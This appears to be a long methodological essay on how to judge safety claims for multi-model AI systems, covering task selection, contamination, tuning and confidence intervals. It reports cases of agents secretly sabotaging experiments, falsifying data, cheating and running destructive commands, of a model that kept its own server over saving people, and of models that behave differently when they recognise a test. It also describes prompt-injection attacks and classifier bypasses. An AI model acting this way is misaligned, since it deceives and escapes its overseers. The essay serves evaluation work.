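Dividing the work between models creates failures that a single model can't have. In the simplest case, the checking model is given too little context. Anthropic's separate classifiers each read one side of a conversation, and some harmful replies look harmless without the request. Having one classifier read both sides cut the rate of vulnerabilities by about half. The same failure can happen in System S if the checking model approves an agent's steps one at a time. Opening a customer list and emailing a file to an outside address are each routine, but an agent that does both may have leaked the list.

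In a cascade, the larger model can correct the smaller one's false alarms, but it never receives the dangerous cases that the smaller one misses. Improving the larger model doesn't help with those cases, so an evaluator should report the smaller model's miss rate separately.

Even when a classifier correctly flags a harmful reply, faulty software between the models can let some of it reach the user. In one attack on Anthropic's prototype, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak, the output classifier flagged the harmful reply, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of words, reach the user. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error because the classifier worked correctly.

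Routers add the risk of sending a request to the wrong model. Suppose a router chooses between a strong model with a bypass rate of 1% and a cheap one with a bypass rate of 20%, and sends 5% of test attacks to the cheap one. The measured bypass rate is then about 2%, well below Model B's 5%. But any kind of attack that the router misclassifies as a simple request goes to the cheap model, where the bypass rate is 20%. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", and the same applies to a router's pool. If the pool included both Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did far worse in FAR.AI's tests, requests sent to Gemini would get only Gemini's protection unless the router added its own.

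Switching between models can also leave evaluators unsure what they have tested. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers screened every prompt, and the system either refused flagged prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations said they couldn't fully evaluate the model as a result. Anthropic used these safeguards because Fable 5 without them has the same hacking abilities as Claude Mythos 5, which the company did not offer to the general public, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

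Fable 5 would therefore be an awkward choice for Model B. It has a single name, but by the definition used here it is a multi-model system, with its own checks and a fallback. Its behaviour also depends on whether automatic switching is on. According to an Anthropic help page, users can turn this off, and a flagged message then pauses the conversation instead of going to a weaker model. An evaluator who uses Fable 5 as a baseline has to state which setting applied and record which model replied in each trial.

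## Which tasks the systems are tested on

A risk rate applies only to the tasks it was measured on, and a buyer's tasks may be easier, harder or of a different kind. To make a claim about real use, an evaluator has to sample test tasks from that use or weight the results to match its mix of tasks.

Suppose the 500 trials in the running example covered two kinds of task, and a bank plans to use the product almost entirely for the second kind.

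| | Trials per system | Failures of Model B | Failures of System S | Share of the bank's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests involving confidential data | 200 | 22 (11%) | 2 (1%) | 5% |
| Changes to customer accounts | 300 | 3 (1%) | 3 (1%) | 95% |
| All tasks | 500 | 25 (5%) | 5 (1%) | 100% |

The rate the bank should expect is

expected rate = sum over all kinds of task of (share of real tasks × risk rate on that kind)

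For Model B this is 5% × 11% + 95% × 1% = 1.5%, and for System S it is 5% × 1% + 95% × 1% = 1.0%. The reduction is 33% instead of 80% because confidential data, where System S does much better, made up 40% of the test but makes up only 5% of the bank's work.

A random sample of the bank's past tasks would need no weighting, but it could miss rare dangers. If one task in 1,000 could lead to the permanent deletion of a customer's records, a random sample of 500 would more likely than not contain none. The evaluator can add extra tasks like this and give them a small weight in the total. Deliberate attacks are harder to weight, because attackers choose their own requests and repeat whatever works.

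### Coverage, difficulty, realism and contamination

Coverage is how fully a task set includes the kinds of task that the claim is about. Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024* has broad coverage, with 7,723 items based on risks named in government regulations and company policies. Narrow coverage favours whichever product is stronger in the areas tested. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Claude Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. A tester who covered only one of these topics could report an improvement or a decline, depending on which one.

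Difficulty is how often systems fail on the tasks. If a set is so easy that every good system passes, or so hard that every system fails, its scores can't be used to rank those systems. Stanford AIMS marks AIR-Bench as saturated, which usually means that the leading models' scores are too close to the top to distinguish between them.

The choice of tasks can also favor one system. Suppose Model B and System S are equally safe, each failing on a random 10% of tasks. The seller runs Model B once on 1,000 candidate tasks, keeps the 100 it failed and adds 100 that it passed. Model B's recorded failure rate on these 200 tasks is therefore 50%. System S then runs on the same 200 and fails 20, or 10%. The seller can now report an 80% reduction in failures, even though the two are equally safe. Running Model B again on the chosen tasks would expose the problem in this example because its failures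 are random, but not if the seller had selected tasks that Model B consistently fails.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), discloses this kind of selection. The researchers looked for simulated workplace situations in which AI agents would misbehave, and adjusted the details until they found some. In one, an agent objects to an experiment it has to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while the other 11 models did so in one of their 220 runs combined. But the researchers had developed the scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn readers not to rank models by these rates. A different version of the scenario might have led the other models to sabotage the experiment more often.

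Realism is how closely the tasks resemble the situations the system will face in use. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and the researchers attribute many such failures to models misunderstanding their surroundings. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the 30% rate does not predict how often this would happen in real homes. Still, a product that describes safe behaviour well would score higher on a written test than one that is better at carrying it out.

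Contamination means that a system's training data included test items. A model may then have learned the right responses to those items without becoming safer on others. Suppose the training data for System S's checking model included 300 of the 500 test tasks, and the checking model now stops every failure on them. On the other 200 tasks, System S fails 5% of the time, the same rate as Model B on all 500. System S has 10 failures in total and Model B has 25, but this 60% reduction would vanish on new tasks. Contamination is more likely in a multi-model system than in a single model, because any of its models may have been trained on the items. One check is to compare results on old items with results on items written after all the models finished training.

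### Holistic AI's audit of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In early 2025, the London firm Holistic AI gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, a perfect score for security. The audit shows how a broad headline claim can rest on a small task set. It used 37 jailbreak prompts and 200 further prompts on sensitive topics, according to the Fortune article *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (Lazzaro, 2025).

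| | Jailbreak prompts blocked, of 37 | Unsafe answers to the other 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 37 | 4 (2%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12 | 22 (11%) |
| Grok-3 | 1 | Not tested |

The 37 prompts tested resistance to known attacks. Failing them is informative, since anyone could have found the same attacks and used them against DeepSeek R1 or Grok-3. Passing them is much weaker evidence, because a developer can train a model to refuse well-known attacks without making it better at resisting new ones.

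The jailbreak prompts also did not separate Claude from o1, because both models blocked all of them. Claude leads because o1 gave four unsafe answers to the other 200 prompts. For those prompts, "unsafe" included pseudoscientific health advice, subtle bias in hiring recommendations and risky investment tips without a disclaimer. These are real faults, but they have little to do with a model's security against attackers.

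The results for DeepSeek R1 show how far a bypass rate can depend on the prompts. R1 blocked 12 of Holistic AI's 37 prompts, a bypass rate of 68%. Lazzaro also mentions an audit by Cisco and university researchers in which R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts, a bypass rate of 100%. Neither number is R1's bypass rate in general, although some of the gap between them may come from different judges.

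### PatternWall and Sensus

PatternWall and Sensus are two parts of a commercial safeguard that Pinkston tested in 2026. PatternWall examines prompts before they reach a model, and Sensus examines the model's output. Pinkston added them to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1. Pinkston tested the systems on 12 purpose-built, multi-turn attack sequences and 120 selected tasks from CyberGym, a test of whether AI can exploit software flaws.

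The safeguard detected 76.7–98.3% of the attacks in the single-turn tasks and 77.1% of those in the conversations. A feedback loop between the two parts caught up to five more turns and raised detection in the conversations to 91.4%. The models' own protections stopped 0–81.7% of attacks, depending on the model and the type of attack.

If five turns make a difference of 14.3 percentage points, this part of the test had about 35 turns. That matches the reported percentages, since 27 out of 35 is 77.1% and 32 out of 35 is 91.4%. Turns from one conversation share a topic and a style of attack, so this part of the test is better counted as 12 attacks than as 35 separate pieces of evidence.

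The test can show that the safeguard catches many attacks that these models let through, at least attacks like the 12 that Pinkston wrote. This is useful to know for a product meant to work with any model. But Pinkston concludes that such safeguards give consistent protection "regardless of underlying model behavior", a claim about far more attacks and models than the test included. The results for the single-turn tasks also weren't very consistent, ranging from 92 to 118 detections out of 120.

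The 120 CyberGym tasks all concern a single kind of harm, so a filter that flagged every message about software flaws would catch all of them. To rule out such a filter, a tester would also need harmless security tasks. The 120 tasks were chosen from a larger set, and results on them support a claim about CyberGym as a whole if the choice was random, but only about those tasks if they were picked by hand.

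### Hanzo AI's trolley problems

Hanzo AI sells Kai, a decision model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. *Your AI is Planning To Kill You* (Kelling, 2026), a post by the company's chief executive, argues that Kai protects human life and that Claude Opus 5.5 does not. The argument relies on tasks that Hanzo chose, so it needs the same scrutiny as any seller's claim.

The largest group of tasks is 5,240 versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from one group of people to another. In 672 of them, pulling the lever kills more people than doing nothing. Claude Haiku 5.5 pulled it in 445 of these, but Opus 5.5 never did. Kelling then moved the dilemmas to places such as hospitals and power grids. In 301 cases, a runaway object threatened both people and vital infrastructure, and Opus sacrificed the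 infrastructure in 258 (85.7%). When given a system administrator's tools, Opus ran needlessly destructive commands in 46.9% of cases.

The trolley setups evidently come from *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, 2026), which was published 11 days earlier and compared 14 decision models, also using 672 setups. Landes gave the models a typical dilemma in 24 wordings, each with the consequences described in two orders, and warns that the resulting 48 versions are not 48 independent trials. Since 672 is 14 × 48, the setups may contain only 14 different dilemmas. Adding versions of a dilemma shows how sensitive a model is to wording, but doesn't test it on new situations.

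The wording of a prompt can greatly change the result. One model, Jev, had to choose between five people and its own server. It scored pulling the lever, which would save the people, at about 0.7 with one prompt and about 0.4 with a shorter prompt that described the server's fate first. When 20 people were at risk, Jev saved them in 32 of the 48 versions and kept its server in the other 16, but Kelling reports only that it chose its server.

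Kelling's trolley table compares Kai with five models, but not with Opus 5.5. Kai could at best have tied with Opus 5.5 on the check of whether a model pulls the lever when doing so kills more people. The post is also inconsistent about what Hanzo tested. According to one passage, the benchmark measures the model alone, but according to another, Kai runs with a policy layer, a set of fixed rules that can override the model's choice. If those rules forbid what the test counts as an error, Kai passes because Hanzo wrote both the rules and the test.

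Another problem is that the right answer in the 301 infrastructure cases is debatable. Opus appears to have chosen to spare people in immediate danger over equipment such as a hospital's backup oxygen supply. Hanzo counts this as a failure, and it might be one if patients were about to need the oxygen, but many people would make the same choice. The cases also force a choice, whereas an agent at work could often stop and ask somebody.

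If others confirmed the results, the tasks could show that a model's good record on trolley problems does not carry over to less familiar settings, which would fit with the robot experiments. They still could not show how often Opus 5.5 or Kai causes harm in real use, where such dilemmas hardly ever arise. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives a very different impression of the model. It reports the company's best results yet across thousands of simulated scenarios and far fewer actions that are hard to reverse, though it adds that the testing "still has limits". Each company's tasks favour its own product, so a buyer would learn more from tasks that neither company chose.

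### Tuning on the test

Developers improve a product by running it on tasks and fixing the failures they find. If they then report results on the same tasks, the product has an advantage that the baseline did not have.

Suppose System S and Model B both fail 25 times on 500 tasks. The developer of System S studies its 25 failures, rewrites the checking model's instructions until only 5 remain, and advertises an 80% reduction. On 500 new tasks of the same kind, Model B again fails 25 times and System S fails 15 times, a reduction of 40%. The other half of the advertised reduction came from fitting the instructions to the original tasks.

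Tuning can produce an apparent gain even if nobody reads the failures. If a developer tried 20 versions of a product, all exactly as safe as Model B, with a true risk rate of 5%, their results over 500 trials each would still differ by chance. The expected number of failures is 25, but the best of the 20 versions would typically have only about 16. Reporting that version's score would show a reduction of roughly a third.

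A multi-model system has many adjustable parts, such as the choice of models, the router's rules, each model's instructions and the blocking threshold. Each adjustment is another chance to fit the system to the test. Kelling's post includes a section headed "Training the rule in, not the wording", which suggests that Hanzo trained Kai on the principle behind the trolley test. Training on the principle is better than memorising the questions, but a comparison with a model that had no such training still mainly measures the effect of the training.

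The remedy is a held-out set, meaning tasks that the developer neither sees nor uses until the product is finished. The developer can tune on other tasks as much as it likes, then run both products once on the held-out set and report that result. If the developer changes the product after a disappointing result, those tasks are no longer held out, and the next comparison needs new ones.

### Private test items

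Gray Swan keeps the items in its Frontier Hazard Tracker private so that they stay out of training data. Its researchers write the tests and run them on new models as those are released. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, though the results for chemical misuse and biological misuse each cover 54. Many of the attacks come from the company's public competitions, in which participants have attacked 147 models since September 2024 without being told which model they faced.

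Private items make contamination and tuning much harder but don't rule them out. If a model runs only on its provider's computers, an evaluator has to send the items there to test it, and the provider could in principle keep them.

The main drawback is that nobody outside Gray Swan can check the tasks for errors or judge how closely they resemble a particular company's work. Chouldechova and colleagues could spot mislabelled prompts only because they could read them. The cheating rate on the tracker is a mean over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the others would score 4%. A buyer would need to know which scenario it was to judge whether that 4% should worry them.

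The source of the attacks can also affect a comparison. An attack from a competition worked against at least one of the models in that competition. A product that was not in the competition may do better against these stored attacks simply because nobody designed any for it.

Evaluators can reduce the drawbacks of keeping test items secret by publishing a random sample, releasing old items when they replace them, or letting an outside reviewer read the full set under a confidentiality agreement. AIR-Bench, by contrast, makes individual responses public.

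A seller's own private test doesn't prevent the seller from tuning on the tasks, which is the main benefit of keeping a test secret. If the developer of System S writes 500 tasks and shows them to nobody, the developer can still tune the system on them, and buyers can't inspect them.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioral tests.

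Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model can often tell tests from real use even when its reasoning does not mention this. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test and reran some of its tests. The model became modestly more likely to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, while most other results changed little. The suppression had little effect on recognition that the model left unstated, so the full effect of awareness may be larger.

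Anthropic also offers a more innocent explanation, that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects suspicious requests, in which case it would also do this with real ones. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind likewise argued that models recognise tests because the tests share obvious features, and that we should expect models to behave differently in an artificial setting. Even on this view, the test result is a poor guide to behaviour in real use.

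Apollo Research, an outside tester, received one early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, according to the system card passage in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo gave no formal assessment in the time it had because the model so often mentioned being tested.

In a September 2026 test by Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a relative reduction of 99.5%. But Astra also mentioned being tested more often, in 41–51% of samples, against 16% for Sol according to Forkast. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

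The suspicions Astra voiced about being tested can't explain the gap by themselves. If it voiced them in 51% of the runs with data labels and all the falsification took place in the other 49%, the rate in those runs would still be only about 0.35%. Awareness could explain the gap only if Astra also recognised the test in most of the runs where it voiced no suspicion, and reading its reasoning can't rule that out.

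OpenAI has since found that tests can also make models look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

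One plausible reason is that an agent may mistake a safety test for a test of skill. It may then try to finish the job whatever the consequences, ignoring a warning that it would follow in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A seller could therefore favor System S by mentioning safety in its instructions but not in Model B's, even if both detected that they were being tested.

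### Recognition in a multi-model system

These studies tested single models, so whether a multi-model system recognises tests more or less often is still a matter of argument.

Having several models could make a system more likely to recognise a test. If three models each have a 20% chance of recognising it and their chances are independent, at least one will do so 49% of the time. A model that writes "this looks like a test" in a draft or note may also alert the next model that reads it.

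Dividing up the work could instead make a test harder for the models to recognize. A model that sees only one step of a task may never come across the unlikely story or oddly convenient file that might give the test away. An orchestrator may also rewrite the request and remove such clues. If the system always gives its models the same instructions and tools, a test looks more like ordinary use.

A router that sends a task to Gemini instead of Claude could also change how often the system suspects a test. In the sabotage scenario of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of 20 runs, while the models from other companies each did so in at most 2 of 20. Gemini did not behave better when it voiced suspicion. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8.

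The main model in System S might behave well because it expects the checking model to review its work. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning metagaming, a term that covers reasoning about oversight or scoring outside the story of the task, including but not limited to suspecting a test. Since the review also takes place in real use, the main model could behave well there too, but it might stop if a customer switched the checking model off.

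A comparison can mislead if the two products recognise tests at different rates. Suppose both fail in 10% of trials when they don't recognise a test and never when they do. If Model B recognises 20% of the tests and System S recognises 60%, their measured risk rates are 8% and 4%. System S appears to halve the risk, although both products would fail equally often in real use.

An evaluator can check whether the models recognise that they are being tested by searching the reasoning, drafts and notes of Model B and every model in System S for mentions of a test. Because models can recognise a test without mentioning it, the evaluator should also rebuild some tasks from records of real work and see whether the gap between the products stays the same. The most direct check, which Hsu and Arnesen used, is to compare each product's test results with its behaviour in similar situations in actual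 use.

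## How many trials are needed to compare two rates

Even with a fair baseline and well-chosen tasks, System S could beat Model B by luck. Models' behavior varies between runs, so repeating the same test will usually give slightly different failure counts. The size of the gap that luck can produce depends mainly on the number of failures and how many separate tasks they came from. The calculations here assume the judge's verdicts are correct, since running more trials does not fix the judge's errors.

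### Five failures against one

In the smallest version of the standing example, Model B failed in 5 of 20 trials and System S in 1 of 20. Suppose the two are in fact equally safe. The six failures could then have fallen anywhere among the 40 trials, as if someone had written the outcomes on 40 cards, shuffled them and dealt 20 to each system. The chance that exactly *k* of the six failures go to System S is

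C(20, *k*) × C(20, 6 − *k*) ÷ C(40, 6)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This comes to 8.1% for one failure and 1.0% for none, so System S would do at least this well 9.1% of the time by luck. Model B would do equally well just as often, which makes the chance of so large a gap in either direction 18%.

This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and 0.18 is its p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both systems had the same true rate. It is not the probability that the systems are equally safe, which would also depend on what else is known about them. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If System S had failed in none of its 20 trials instead of one, the p-value would have been 0.047, and the result would have counted as significant.

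With 25 failures in 500 trials against 5 in 500, the reduction is still 80%, but the p-value is below 0.001, so luck is now a very poor explanation for it.

### A range for the reduction

A p-value does not tell a buyer how large the improvement is. For that, an evaluator calculates a 95% confidence interval, using a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The simplest formula for a single rate from *n* independent trials is

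rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ *n*)

Defense One (2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet in 19 of 122 tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The rate is 15.6%, and the formula gives a range of 9% to 22%. AISI had deliberately made the environment permissive and switched off some security features, so the range applies to agents under those conditions.

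For a relative reduction, the calculation uses the ratio of the two rates. If System S has *x* failures in *n* trials and Model B has *y* failures in *n* trials, the limits of the ratio *s* ÷ *b* are

(*s* ÷ *b*) × exp(±1.96 × √(1/*x* − 1/*n* + 1/*y* − 1/*n*))

With 5 and 25 failures in 500 trials each, the square root is 0.486 and the limits are 0.077 and 0.518. Subtracting the limits from 1 gives a reduction of between 48% and 92%. The same formula gives very different ranges for the three sets of counts that fit the seller's claim.

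| Failures of Model B | Failures of System S | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 80% | −56% to 97% |
| 25 in 500 | 5 in 500 | 80% | 48% to 92% |
| 250 in 500 | 50 in 500 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

The negative number in the top row means that System S could have a risk rate 56% higher than Model B's. (The formula is rough for counts this small, but a more exact one would not rescue the claim.)

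In the middle row, the absolute reduction is 4 percentage points, with an interval of about 1.9 to 6.1. A company with 10,000 tasks a month would therefore expect the switch to prevent about 400 failures a month, with an interval of about 190 to 610.

### Repeated runs of the same task

These formulas assume that the trials are independent. Many evaluators write a modest number of tasks and run each several times, which breaks the assumption. If Model B deletes the wrong file once, it will probably do so again on the same task. Its 25 failures in 500 trials could come from 25 tasks, or from three tasks that it fails nearly every time.

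Statisticians call this clustering. They measure it with the within-task correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if every task is equally likely to cause a failure and 1 if each task always fails or always passes. At an average risk rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.5, a system that has failed a task once has a 52.5% chance of failing it on the next run. With *m* runs per task,

independent trials that the runs are worth = total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

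If the 500 trials are 50 tasks run 10 times each, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 500 runs are worth about 91 independent trials. The margin of error on the logarithmic scale in the ratio formula grows by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3. The interval for the reduction then runs from −87% (an 87% increase) to 98%, which includes zero even though the counts are still 25 and 5.

More runs of the same tasks help only up to a point.

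| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Worth in independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 67 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 91 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 99 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

Whether to make this correction depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation. NIST's *New Report* explains that a score can describe either benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because the evaluator could have drawn other questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the larger population.

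A buyer almost always wants generalized accuracy.

The guidance also describes generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every AI model together. They often give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions about the data. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST applied them to 22 language models and found two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, their performance differed less between questions, but their answers to the same question varied more. The averages alone could not have shown that repeated runs would help more on the logic problems.

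### Zero failures in 720 attempts

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing and running software with an AI agent. In its Auto Mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks dangerous ones, so the user no longer has to approve every step. In this mode, Claude Code is a multi-model system as defined here, with a main model and a checker.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs before making the mode the default in August 2026. The test covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one 10 times. An attack succeeded if it would have led to irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The baseline was GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's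 rival tool Codex, with and without Auto-review, a comparable feature. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Bypass rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Auto Mode on | 0.00% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| The latest Claude models, no safeguards added | 0.09% on average | about 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review on | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
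| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

(The 2,160 assumes that the average covers the same three Claude models.)

The simple formula for an interval fails here, because with no failures it gives 0% ± 0%. An evaluator can instead ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If the true bypass rate is *t*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *t*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

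upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

If all 720 attempts are independent, the bound is 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always come out the same way, there are effectively only 72 independent attempts, and the bound is 4%. In NIST's terms, the 0.4% applies to the average over these 72 scenarios, and the 4% is the cautious figure for other scenarios of the same kind. Under either bound, an observed rate of 0.00% does not show that the true rate is zero.

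The 42-to-0 lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to judge than it looks, because Anthropic's article does not say how many scenarios the 42 successes came from. With ten runs per scenario, they came from at least five. If they came from exactly five, the comparison is 5 of 72 scenarios against 0 of 72, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.06. With six or more, the p-value is below 0.05.

The second row of the table is more relevant to a claim about combining models. About 2 of 2,160 attacks succeeded against the Claude models without Auto Mode, and none succeeded with it. A difference of two would arise by chance about half the time even if Auto Mode had no effect. The test is therefore good evidence that these attacks rarely work on these Claude models, but almost no evidence that Auto Mode is the reason. For GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, Auto-review cut the number of successful attacks from 137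 to 42.

Zero events in a small set of trials can be very weak evidence that the true rate is low. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, which tests the same kind of attack on coding agents, reports zero false positives across all models and runs. Its set contains 35 samples with an attack and 10 harmless ones. If only the 10 harmless samples count as independent, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 26%. An evaluator needs about 3,000 independent trials with no events to show that a rate is below 0.1%.

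### Why no interval covers untested scenarios

Later in August, a researcher tested Claude Code in Auto Mode with an attack that was not among the 72 scenarios. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, three versions of the attack succeeded in 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 runs. With only five runs per version, the 95% interval for 3 of 5 is wide, from about 15% to 95%, but even its lower end is far above both upper bounds from the commissioned test.

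Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, argues that both results can be honest, because the 0.00% means only that this configuration resisted these 72 attacks. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose that one in every 1,000 possible attacks works 60% of the time and the other 999 never work. A random sample of 72 attacks has a 93% chance of including none that work. The average bypass rate over all attacks is 0.06%, well under either bound, but an attacker who finds a working attack will use only that one and succeed 60% of the time.

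A confidence interval describes what would happen if the evaluator drew more scenarios in the same way. It doesn't cover scenarios that this method would never produce, or an attacker who searches for the worst one. More runs don't change this. Ten times as many attempts on the same 72 scenarios would have lowered the first bound to 0.04%, but the successful attack would still have worked.

### How many trials to plan for

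An evaluator can calculate the necessary number of trials in advance. Power is the probability that a test will give a significant result if a difference of a certain size really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the number of independent tasks per system is about

*n* = 7.85 × (*b* × (1 − *b*) + *s* × (1 − *s*)) ÷ (*b* − *s*)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power.

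| True rate of Model B | True rate of System S | Independent tasks per system | Failures to expect, both systems together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 65 |
| 5% | 1% | 280 | 17 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 70 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1,460 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 71 |

Detecting a halving of the failure rate takes around 70 failures in total, and detecting an 80% reduction takes around 17, however rare failures are (last column). As models get safer, it takes more tasks to collect that many failures.

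In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Reliably telling two such rates apart takes about 620 independent runs per model.

Clustering raises the number of runs needed. With 10 runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate would take about 2,600 tasks and 26,000 runs per system. This could still be cheaper than running more tasks once each if each task takes an expert a day to write and a run costs a few cents.

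The test with 20 trials per system was too small to reliably detect even a large difference. If the true rates were 25% and 5%, it would give a significant result only about 30% of the time. Significant results from small tests also tend to overstate the true difference. If System S really halved the risk, from 20% to 10%, nearly every significant result from 20 trials each would show a reduction of at least 70%, because smaller gaps would not reach significance. A seller who runs many small tests and publishes only the significant ones will therefore advertise reductions that are too large, even if every published number is accurate.

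### Running both systems on the same tasks

The formulas above assume that the two systems' results are independent. In a paired design, the evaluator runs both systems on the same tasks and compares their results on each one. Tasks that both systems pass or both fail don't help show which is safer, so the comparison uses only the tasks where they disagree. If the systems are equally safe, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. The exact form of McNemar's test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. This p-value is 0.03 when there are six disagreements and all favour System S, and 0.06 when there are five.

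Anthropic's article includes a large example, in which the baseline is a human. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to work with a coding agent. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a request for permission with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto Mode then judged the same commands. The published totals imply this table:

| | Auto Mode blocked the command | Auto Mode allowed it |
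|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto Mode blocked 89% of the commands, and the testers blocked 13.6%. Of the 806 commands on which they disagreed, Auto Mode alone blocked 800, too many to explain by chance. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that Auto Mode let through, which the two rates alone would not show. Adding a human reviewer like these testers after the classifier would have stopped very few additional commands.

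It is less clear how far the 89% applies to other commands, because the article does not state how many different dangerous commands the vendor used. If the vendor showed everyone the same 20, the study tested 1,053 people but only 20 commands, and the interval around Auto Mode's rate should reflect a sample size of 20.

Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed most when the two systems tend to fail on the same tasks. If System S fails only on tasks that Model B also fails, distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 1,570 tasks instead of 4,700. If their failures are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the number. With several runs per task, the evaluator can calculate the difference between the two failure rates on each task and analyse those differences, which accounts for both clustering and pairing. If Model B's 25 failures all came from three tasks, at most three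 tasks could favour System S. Even if all three did, with none favouring Model B, the p-value would be 0.25.

A paired comparison can also show what an update made worse. After Anthropic strengthened Auto Mode's classifier, Apollo Research retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Comparing only the overall rates before and after the update would have shown just the net improvement.

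### Showing that a system is at least as safe

Some sellers claim only that their system is as safe as the baseline, perhaps because its advantage is price or speed. Anthropic similarly asked whether Auto Mode was "as safe or safer" than an average user who approves each step.

A lack of significant difference does not show that a system is at least as safe as the baseline. Suppose Model B and System S each fail in 5 of 500 trials. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% interval runs from −1.2 to +1.2 percentage points. If Model B's true failure rate is 1%, System S's could be 2.2%, more than twice as high. With only 20 trials each, almost no two products would differ significantly, so a seller who treats a lack of significant difference as proof that its system is as safe benefits from running fewer trials.

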